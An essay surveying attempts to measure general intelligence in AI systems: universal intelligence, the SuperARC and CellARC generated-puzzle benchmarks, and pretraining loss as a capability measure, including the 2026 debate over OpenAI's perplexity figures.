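The closest thing to a test of universal intelligence is Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test, in which twelve language models continued sequences. It belongs to the same mathematical family but leaves out the actions, rewards and exploration that universal intelligence adds. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a possible next step, with each game rated by the complexity of its solution instead of its description. These two complexities can differ greatly. Legg and Hutter give the example of an enormously complex environment that is as easy as possible because it gives the full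 reward whatever the agent does.

### How much do complex environments count?

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that the definition favours agents that do well in simple environments. Alexander says an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though there are finitely many of these and infinitely many more complex ones. Being brilliant at designing drugs could add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a realistic laboratory takes far more than 100 bits to describe.

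The figure of 100 bits is less certain than the general point. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, but the number of possible environments also grows with length, which offsets much of the loss. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable BF programs, just under 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. Many of the environments with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. A BF symbol is worth a little over three bits, so those programs are about 100 bits long. Some long programs may describe environments that shorter programs could also produce, which would make this distribution look more complex than it is.

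Environments below Alexander's limit can therefore be far from trivial. But the weights sum to at most 1, so beyond some length, all remaining environments together must count for very little. This limit depends on the language.

Alexander instead treats environments as voters. Each votes for whichever agent earns more in it, regardless of the margin or the environment's complexity. In the two-environment example, A and B would get one vote each. With infinitely many voters, a majority can't be found by counting, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win.

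The method can be used to prove theorems about intelligence. One concerns a simple kind of team, which follows one of its two members depending on the first thing it observes. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the matching member of another, the first team is more intelligent too. But the method can't be used to test anything, because mathematicians have proved both that the kind of ultrafilter it needs exists and that nobody can give an example of one. Different ultrafilters can also give different winners, so Alexander's approach replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

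### Is the world simple?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome a definition that connects intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Particles combine to form galaxies and organic molecules combine to form mammals, so simplicity and complexity exist side by side. They accept that machine learning researchers can have good reasons to prefer simple models, such as needing less computation and predicting new data better, but those reasons don't require the truth to be simple.

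Dominitz and Manski also call "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret in very different ways. This part of the objection is weaker, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a language. The point still has some force, because there is no agreed way to choose that language.

Legg and Hutter had defended the razor in 2007. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, and they argue that this one belongs in a measure of intelligence because using the razor is intelligent, even when it leads to disaster. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player to say yes or no to each in turn. For the first twelve, a player who says yes gets the note. Any sensible player then says yes to the 13th, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure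 that gives the sensible player the higher score on average, despite cases like this one.

The defence works only if patterns usually continue, an assumption that Dominitz and Manski want justified. Experience offers some support, since people who expect familiar patterns to continue mostly do well. But it doesn't show that an environment becomes half as likely with each extra bit, let alone which language to count the bits in.

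Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory, whose first step doesn't need weights. A decision maker rules out an option if another does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski accept that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. In the two-environment example, the first step rules out neither agent, because each does better in one environment.

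If the list includes all computable environments, the step rules out nothing. Leike and Hutter prove that no way of behaving is worse than another in this sense, because for any two that differ, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Ranking agents across all computable environments therefore requires weighting the environments, and the ranking depends on which weighting people choose.

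### How the definition fares on the five checks

Nobody knows whether universal intelligence predicts success on other tasks. The exact score can't be computed, and Legg and Veness compared their results only with their own expectations. A more informative test would be whether an agent's score on random programs predicts how quickly it learns to play a video game or control a robot.

Legg and Veness report that when Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and machines in small, randomly generated environments, the people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning, the method behind Q(0). Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If they are right, such tests can misrepresent how people and algorithms would compare in the situations people usually face.

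The exact definition fails the check on arbitrary choices because changing the language can reverse any ranking that matters. The 2011 test passed a mild version of this check, but nobody has published results for the same agents with a very different language.

The definition's main strength is that it can be used to compare systems built in different ways. It requires only that a system can receive and send signals, so it could apply to a neural network, a thousand-line program or a person pressing buttons. However, the form of the signals can still favour one system over another. For example, BF environments produce streams of whole numbers, which are all MC-AIXI needs but which people would find difficult to work with.

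An agent can raise its exact score only by earning more reward, which is hard to do without gaining some kind of capability. But that capability could come from an enormous lookup table. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves. Block would deny that such a machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments.

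The practical test is easier to exploit. Legg and Veness note that if the reference machine were a language built around lists, the fastest way to raise an agent's score would be to make it better at environments with lists. A developer could tune an agent to BF programs in the same way, and its higher score might mean little in other environments.

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as objective and in no way anthropocentric. Their formula contains no human data, but people have to choose the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Veness chose BF for its simplicity. They suggest that anyone who prefers a complex reference machine should make it resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The test would then better reflect the problems that agents actually meet, but somebody would have to decide which features of the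 world to include.

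## Can test questions be generated from mathematics alone?

Legg and Veness drew their test programs at random, so nobody had to write any questions. Other researchers have tried similar ideas on language models, letting a computer generate the questions and using mathematics to set the difficulty and mark the answers.

After the trouble with SWE-bench, generated questions are attractive because a computer can always produce more, so a leaked set matters little, and nobody has to check an answer key by hand. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a model a sequence of data and ask for the shortest program that produces it. They think it highly unlikely that models have seen the questions in training, and they consider the score impossible to game because it depends only on how much the program compresses the sequence.

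Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues make bolder claims for a similar test in *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026). They say it measures progress towards general intelligence and superintelligence without depending on how people think.

### Understanding as compression

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues hold that understanding data means finding a short program that generates them, and they take the history of science as their model. Newton's laws replaced long records of planetary positions with a few equations. But Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit, and correcting for it made the explanation longer. General relativity then explained Mercury's orbit along with everything Newton's laws had explained.

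The main version of their test uses sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose the sequence is 0101010101010101. A model could reproduce it in three ways:

- Print 0101010101010101.
- Put a 1 in positions 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and a 0 everywhere else.
- Write 01 eight times.

All three answers are correct, but only "write 01 eight times" contains a rule. Repeating the rule once more also predicts the next two digits, 01. The researchers therefore treat compression and prediction as aspects of one ability. They don't claim that this ability is the whole of intelligence, and they accept that a system could excel at SuperARC without common sense.

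### Counting what tiny programs produce

To score such answers, the researchers need to know how complex each sequence is. They can only estimate a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and ordinary compression software does this poorly. It mostly detects repetition, so it treats the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate them. Hector Zenil, the senior researcher behind SuperARC, reports in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) that it also works badly on sequences shorter than about 1,000 bits.

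Zenil and others developed an alternative, the coding theorem method (CTM). Like Legg and Veness's sampling, it relies on the fact that short programs come up far more often than long ones in a random draw, so sequences that a short program can produce are common.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to all 26,559,922,791,424 Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape and writes symbols according to a table of rules. The team used symmetries and other shortcuts to avoid running every machine. Some machines never stop, so the team gave up on any that was still running after 500 steps. This cutoff loses some results, because one five-state machine is known to stop only after 47,176,870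 steps. The team argued that the sample was still large enough to be representative.

They then counted how often each sequence appeared:

CTM(s) = −log₂ (machines that produce s / machines that stop)

If one in 1,024 of the machines that stop produces a sequence, the sequence's estimated complexity is 10 bits. If about one in a million does, the estimate is 20 bits.

This works only for very short sequences. For longer ones, the block decomposition method (BDM) cuts the sequence into blocks, looks up each block's CTM value and adds the values together. A repeated block counts once, plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurs:

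BDM(s) = Σ [CTM(block) + log₂(occurrences)]

Suppose a sequence of 36 digits is split into three blocks of 12. Two are identical, each with a complexity of 30 bits, and the third has a complexity of 25 bits. BDM counts the repeated block once and adds 1 bit for the repetition, so the total is 30 + 1 + 25 = 56 bits, compared with 85 if every block counted in full. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that BDM can miss patterns that cross block boundaries, and that a different block size can change which sequences rank as more complex.

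Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects to CTM itself. The theorem that connects frequency with complexity allows for an unknown constant, which CTM ignores. Vitányi expects this constant to be much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities that CTM estimates are mostly below 20. The possible error is therefore several times larger than most of the estimates, and Vitányi calls the method "only suggestive".

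In a review that is partly a reply to Vitányi, Zenil concedes that nothing proves the constant to be small or the rankings to be robust. Zenil defends CTM with experiments in which different kinds of small machine rank the most frequent sequences in similar orders, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Zenil also points out that compression software has an unknown constant of its own. These are good reasons to trust CTM when it ranks one simple sequence below another, but weaker reasons to trust a ratio of two complexities, which SuperARC also needs.

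Vitányi adds that some reference machines are worse than others. If a machine required every program to be typed twice, all complexities would double, so no constant could correct for the difference. *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity* proposes a reference machine that avoids this problem, though the choice of machine could still matter a lot for short sequences.

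### Every answer correct, and a score of 4%

The researchers gave models 100 binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the answers into four groups and calculated a score, φ, between 0 and 1:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a correct formula that was neither a copy nor a list of positions. ρ₂ is the share for which it correctly listed positions, and ρ₃ the share that it simply printed. Wrong answers earn nothing. Each δ measures how well that group of answers compresses the sequences. For a single answer,

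δ = tanh(complexity of the sequence / complexity of the answer)

where tanh is a function that turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. A plain copy is as complex as the original, so the ratio is 1 and δ is 0.762.

| Model | New formula | Positions | Printed | Wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
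| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence by listing positions, with a δ of 0.419. Dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.042, the best of any language model. Claude 3.7 reproduced 81% of the sequences this way, which gives 0.81 × 0.407 / 10 = 0.033. Claude 3.5 was right only 20% of the time but has the same score, because six of its answers were new formulas, which are not divided by 10. The formulas contributed 0.06 × 0.449 = 0.027, and its 14 lists of positions contributed 0.14 × 0.428 / 10 = 0.006.

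The score does badly on the check for arbitrary choices because its winner changes easily with the weights. Giving more credit for a rule than for a copy is reasonable, but nothing in the mathematics requires the weights to be 1, 1/10 and 1/100. If lists of positions counted for 1/20 instead of 1/10, Claude 3.5 would come first with 0.030, despite getting 80% of the answers wrong, and ChatGPT-4.5 would fall to 0.021. The article also gives an earlier version of the formula without the weights, under which Gemini would beat ChatGPT-4.5 by 0.762 to 0.419 just by copying out every sequence.

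The compression factor, δ, is also flawed because it doesn't measure whether an answer is shorter than the sequence. The researchers found that their complexity estimates were unreliable for short sequences, so they made each complexity in the ratio relative to the simplest and most complex objects of the same size. Suppose a 20-digit sequence has a relative complexity of 0.8, and a model reproduces it with a repetitive 100-symbol formula whose relative complexity is 0.4. The ratio is 2 and δ is 0.964, close to perfect, although the formula is five times as long as the sequence. Yoran and colleagues' test avoids this problem by asking for the shortest program.

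Random sequences are another difficulty. A random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so the best possible answer is to print it, but SuperARC gives that answer a hundredth of the weight it gives a new formula.

The researchers' own method and AIXI top the published table with a perfect 1.000. Nobody can run AIXI, and the article states that CTM and BDM "would achieve" perfect scores and excel "by design", so the 1.000 is better read as defining the top of the scale than as an experimental result. The researchers say their method is not just a giant lookup table, because BDM also combines small programs to explain longer sequences. But a program that does this is no more generally capable than Sanghi and Dowe's, which could pass IQ tests and do nothing else.

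### Newer models, lower scores

Fifteen of the 28 language models in the table scored zero. They include ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. ChatGPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored 0.042, so ChatGPT-5 did worse on SuperARC although it did better on ordinary benchmarks.

The researchers take this as evidence that SuperARC measures something distinct from those benchmarks and arguably more fundamental. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a statement about an early version of the study, suggests that developers are optimising their models for human-centred tests so that they appear more intelligent. In the same statement, Gary Marcus calls the models "brittle" and sees no sign that they are converging on general intelligence.

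But a faulty measure could also disagree with other tests. ChatGPT-5.2 scored zero, meaning it got every answer wrong, while ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got every answer right by copying. It is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 couldn't copy a short row of digits. It may have tried to find real formulas and made mistakes, as GPT-4o and o1-preview did according to the article. If so, the scoring rule rewarded models that didn't try to find formulas. A problem with the prompts or the marking could also explain the zeros. Either explanation seems more likely than a sudden loss of ability in models from several companies.

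To check that the scores were stable, the researchers repeatedly drew between 25 and 100 sequences at random from their set and recalculated the scores. They changed little, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a few unusual sequences. But the check can't detect a problem that affects all 100 sequences, such as a badly chosen weight or prompt.

Changing the kind of sequence made a much bigger difference. When the researchers included sequences of whole numbers, models found more real formulas and scored much higher. The researchers attribute this to models remembering many well-known sequences of this kind that they had seen alongside their formulas. They therefore based the main ranking on binary sequences, which are less likely to appear in training data.

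Memory probably explains part of the improvement, but integers also provide more evidence about the rule. The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 strongly suggest the squares, whereas five binary digits fit many rules equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by generating integer sequences from unpublished formulas. If models still did well, they would be finding rules, and leaving integers out would have hidden a real ability.

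The article's other experiments give more support to its criticism of the models. In one, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to reproduce integer sequences, and most of the correct programs simply printed the numbers. In another, three AI forecasting systems predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple structure, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, but TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. All three did about as well as guessing on random sequences, which no system should be able to predict.

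### Sixty-year-old problems

Models that scored close to zero on SuperARC should be poor at original mathematics if the test measures the ability to find new explanations. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports a counterexample. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of numbers. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it. Language models solved many other decades-old problems in the same period.

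In an interview with Nautilus, Zenil agrees that some of this mathematics is very creative, but says the systems behind it are "no longer LLMs on their own", because developers have connected them to symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. He has long argued that AI needs this combination. He also admits that he was surprised by how much language models achieved without it, and now thinks that people who expected general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data were "more right" than he had believed.

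This reply may explain how a model could do badly on SuperARC and well in mathematics, but if the extra software accounts for the difference, a score for the model without it is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Testing the whole system would create a new problem, because a model that can run code could search through small programs itself, much as CTM does. The testers would have to decide which tools to allow, as they did with ARC-AGI-3, and their choice could change the results just as much.

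### Puzzles from cellular automata

CellARC, an independent project from late 2025, also generates its questions by computer, but the solver predicts an outcome instead of writing a formula. In *CELLARC*, Lžičař (2025) argues that puzzles written by people take a lot of work, reflect human habits of thought and are limited to what people can solve. CellARC's puzzles come from cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all change at once. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its neighbours.

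Suppose the colours are 0 and 1, and a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the cells beside it is 1, and 0 otherwise. The row 0001000 then becomes 0010100, and after another step 0100010. This rule has to cover only eight neighbourhoods (combinations of colours for a cell and its two neighbours). A rule with six colours and three neighbours on each side has to cover 279,936.

Each puzzle shows five rows before and after a change, without giving the rule. The solver sees a sixth row and has to predict what it will become. Lžičař can make the puzzles harder by adding colours, widening the neighbourhoods or letting more steps pass between "before" and "after". Three other quantities help to describe the difficulty:

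- Langton's λ is the share of neighbourhoods that don't turn a cell to the background colour, usually 0. It is 4/8, or 0.5, for the rule above. Rules with a high λ tend to produce chaotic patterns.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable each cell's colour is over time.
- Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods in the sixth row that also appear in the examples. If the row has 13 cells and the examples show ten of their neighbourhoods, coverage is 77%. A solver can look up ten answers but has to work out the other three.

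Lžičař first used λ alone to select the hardest puzzles, but it predicted poorly which puzzles AI systems would fail. Coverage predicted this much better. With no minimum coverage, most puzzles were too hard for every system he tried, and with full coverage they were trivial, so he set the minimum at 50%. The difficulty formulas contain no human or AI scores, but he chose among them by looking at what current AI could solve, which is a mild form of the circularity that Hernández-Orallo warns about.

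The finished benchmark has 95,317 training puzzles and two test sets of 1,000 puzzles each. One test set resembles the training puzzles, and the other contains harder puzzles with low coverage and high λ and entropy. Each method's score is the percentage of cells it predicted correctly.

| Method | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (100 puzzles per set) | 62.3% | 48.1% |
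| Small transformer (same 100 puzzles) | 61.2% | 28.1% |
| Small transformer (all 1,000) | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Looking up neighbourhoods in the examples | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Always guessing the commonest colour | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Copying the sixth row unchanged | 32.7% | 18.0% |
| Guessing at random | 29.7% | 17.6% |

The transformer is a neural network of the same broad type as GPT-5, but it has under 10 million weights and was trained only on these puzzles. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than the transformer on the ordinary puzzles but 20 points higher on the harder ones. Scores on only 100 puzzles are imprecise, but that gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

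Even the transformer's result depended on a separate code that it learned for each puzzle during training. Without these codes, it had only the five examples to work from and scored 51.0% on the ordinary puzzles, hardly better than always guessing the most common colour. None of the five other kinds of small network in the main comparison did better than that under the same conditions. GPT-5 also had only the examples, so its lead in finding unfamiliar rules is larger than it appears in the table.

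Lžičař suspects that GPT-5's broad training helped it recognise types of rule. On the ordinary puzzles, GPT-5 did particularly well with rules based on arithmetic, such as adding up the neighbours' colours and taking a remainder. People have written a lot about this kind of arithmetic, so even though no person wrote the puzzles, they may favour a model trained on human writing.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because nobody could score 100%. About a quarter of the training puzzles use rules whose outcomes are random, and the ordinary test set has a similar mix. If the examples don't show what such a rule does to a neighbourhood, a solver can only guess. In a one-step puzzle with two colours and half the neighbourhoods missing, a perfect reasoner would average 75%, so a score of 62.3% may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The harder set mostly tests one family of rules, because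 in 86.8% of its puzzles the next colour depends only on the sum of the colours in the neighbourhood.

### Unlimited questions, unlimited practice

A generator makes memorising answers pointless, but it also gives developers as many practice questions as they want. Yoran and colleagues trained models on the kind of sequence their test generates, and the models compressed such sequences better than earlier methods did. After similar practice, CellARC's small transformer came within about a point of GPT-5 on the test's ordinary puzzles, though it can do nothing else. Both tests therefore have trouble with the check that a score can't be raised without raising capability. A generator that changed its kind of question without warning would be harder to prepare for, but somebody would have to design the new kinds.

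SuperARC also involves human judgment. The researchers describe its low-complexity integer sequences partly as those with a pattern that "a person" can easily recognise. Some of their evidence for CTM also comes from people. In an earlier study, volunteers tried to produce random-looking sequences, and those aged about 25 produced the most complex ones as measured by CTM. The researchers find this encouraging because it agrees with what psychologists know about how mental abilities change with age. This is a sensible check, but it relies on existing knowledge of human minds to support the measure.

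Researchers also can't tell from mathematics alone which generated test to believe. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test uses the same theory of complexity as SuperARC, but its scores broadly agree with those of ordinary benchmarks, while SuperARC gives a score of zero to many of the models that lead those benchmarks. The two tests were given to different sets of models, and the tasks also differed, with models continuing a sequence in the first test and producing a formula in SuperARC. To decide which test better reflects general capability, researchers could check which scores better predict performance on a separate task, such as how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar programming language.

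## Does better prediction of data track general capability?

SuperARC and CellARC test models on short puzzles. Developers of language models already test compression on a much larger scale when they measure prediction loss, because a model that learns to predict text also learns to compress it. Prediction loss needs no questions or answer key, since the next word serves as the answer. There is also far more evidence on whether it tracks general capability than there is for the generated tests, but that evidence is mixed.

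### From a prediction to a compressed file

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The natural logarithm gives a loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender then keeps the stretch that belongs to the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining stretch is 1/64 of the line. Picking out a point in it takes six bits, give or take a bit or two. The receiver runs the same model, divides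 the line in the same way and uses the point to recover the tokens.

The length of the file is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 2,885 bits at a loss of 2.0 nats per token and 2,597 at 1.8. A good compressor can also be turned into a predictor, because storing a text in L bits in effect gives that text a probability of 2^(−L).

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress images and sound. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. These figures leave out the model itself, whose 70 billion weights take up over a hundred gigabytes, so a PNG would require sending less data to a receiver without a copy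 of Chinchilla. Kolmogorov complexity includes the size of the decompression program, but prediction loss leaves it out, which is one reason developers can calculate the loss.

### Two studies from 2024

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested 31 public language models from many organisations. It compared how well each model compressed web pages, code and mathematical papers with its average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits per character nearly always scored higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

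The correlation is strong, but the models varied greatly in size. Bigger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two skills would correlate across such a group. The straight line also depends on measuring ability in percentages, and equal differences in percentage don't correspond to equal differences in ability.

Du and colleagues (2024) controlled for more factors in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text, split into the same tokens. They tested checkpoints from each model on 12 sets of tasks. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same regardless of model size, so a small model trained for a long time could match a large one trained briefly.

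On some tasks, including the multiple-choice exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues call such abilities emergent because models with a higher loss lack them. Other researchers debate whether such jumps are real or come from how the tasks are scored.

Du and colleagues found this pattern while holding the training text, tokens and network design fixed. Developers change all three from one model to the next.

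### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on part of the company's code that it keeps out of their training. The figures are for base models, which have completed only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which models learn to predict data.

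GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written step-by-step reasoning well. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

These differences look small. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 as models progressed from fluent chat to original mathematics.

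Pachocki proposes that companies use a measure based on perplexity as a shared benchmark for general intelligence, and agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

This makes it hard to say how well loss does on the first of the five checks, whether a measure predicts success on new tasks. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also asks how much of the match is due to everything improving over time. Almost any quantity that fell between 2022 and 2026, including the price of a given amount of computing, would correlate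 with the growth of mathematical ability.

### Seven times faster than what?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They plotted the losses of 13 models against release dates and fitted two straight lines, which met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

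If the faster pace continued, models would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, compared with more than three years at the slower pace. The speed-up is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

The figure of seven is rough. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

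The slow line also averages two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is roughly the total drop the line shows for the whole time up to early 2026. Mowshowitz notes that loss then hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Comparing the recent pace with the slow line therefore mostly compares it with this flat period.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this standstill explains much of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, by this account, and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that it is the explanation to beat.

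OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI automating the work. Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, also fit this account. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps partly because it kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A speed-up at two companies is harder to explain as one company's recovery, but the factor of seven probably reflects OpenAI's slow progress in earlier years as much as its fast progress in 2026.

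### Same loss, very different models

After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Recent models get most of their skill at long reasoning from this stage, but OpenAI's loss figures were taken before it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, treats this as a drawback of using loss to set limits. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

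A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises benchmark scores:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability, so a limit on loss would have blocked it before o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller spread, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

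The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of capability began rising faster around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, traces the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch index to OpenAI's models alone and dates Anthropic's to late 2025. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024. Techkoll reports that when OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in METR's own index.

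METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and both indices let them use a lot of it. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. For this to explain 2026 as well, the gains from longer reasoning must have slowed just as the gains from pretraining picked up. That would be something of a coincidence, but it could have happened if OpenAI shifted its effort from reasoning to pretraining.

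Pachocki accepts that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss, but argues that pretraining creates the abilities and later training only draws them out. On this view, loss measures something like potential, and GPT-4o and o3 had the same potential, which OpenAI developed further in o3. Researchers could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and checking whether those with lower loss become more capable. Even if they did, researchers would need a second measure to find out what a finished system can do.

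### Whose text, and in how many pieces?

Loss also depends on the text being predicted. A model trained on a lot of Python will predict Python well, but may be no better at medicine than a model with a higher loss on code. OpenAI chose its own code as the test text because it relies on those numbers most, but it acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

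Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this problem when they combined training methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed text couldn't fairly compare models trained on different texts, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At their largest scale, which was still small, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare.

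A developer can exploit this by adding training text that resembles the test text, which lowers the loss on the test text without much effect on anything else. Developers can practise for benchmarks in the same way. Because OpenAI's code is private, it is hard for competitors to train on, but outsiders also can't check the company's figures.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. The first splits them into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, or 721 bits in total. The second splits them into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4 nats per token, or 692 bits in total. The second model has a worse loss per token but compresses the text better. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

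We can easily answer this part of the objection by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. With one byte per character, the two models score 0.72 and 0.69 bits per byte, which puts them in the right order. Some companies already measure models this way. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, for example, uses bits per byte on private code to compare its models with those of other developers.

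With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code. MAI-2 Base splits text the same way as OpenAI's model, and its loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that companies can compare losses if they share a test set, but the two models might rank differently on another company's code.

### Predicting people's mistakes

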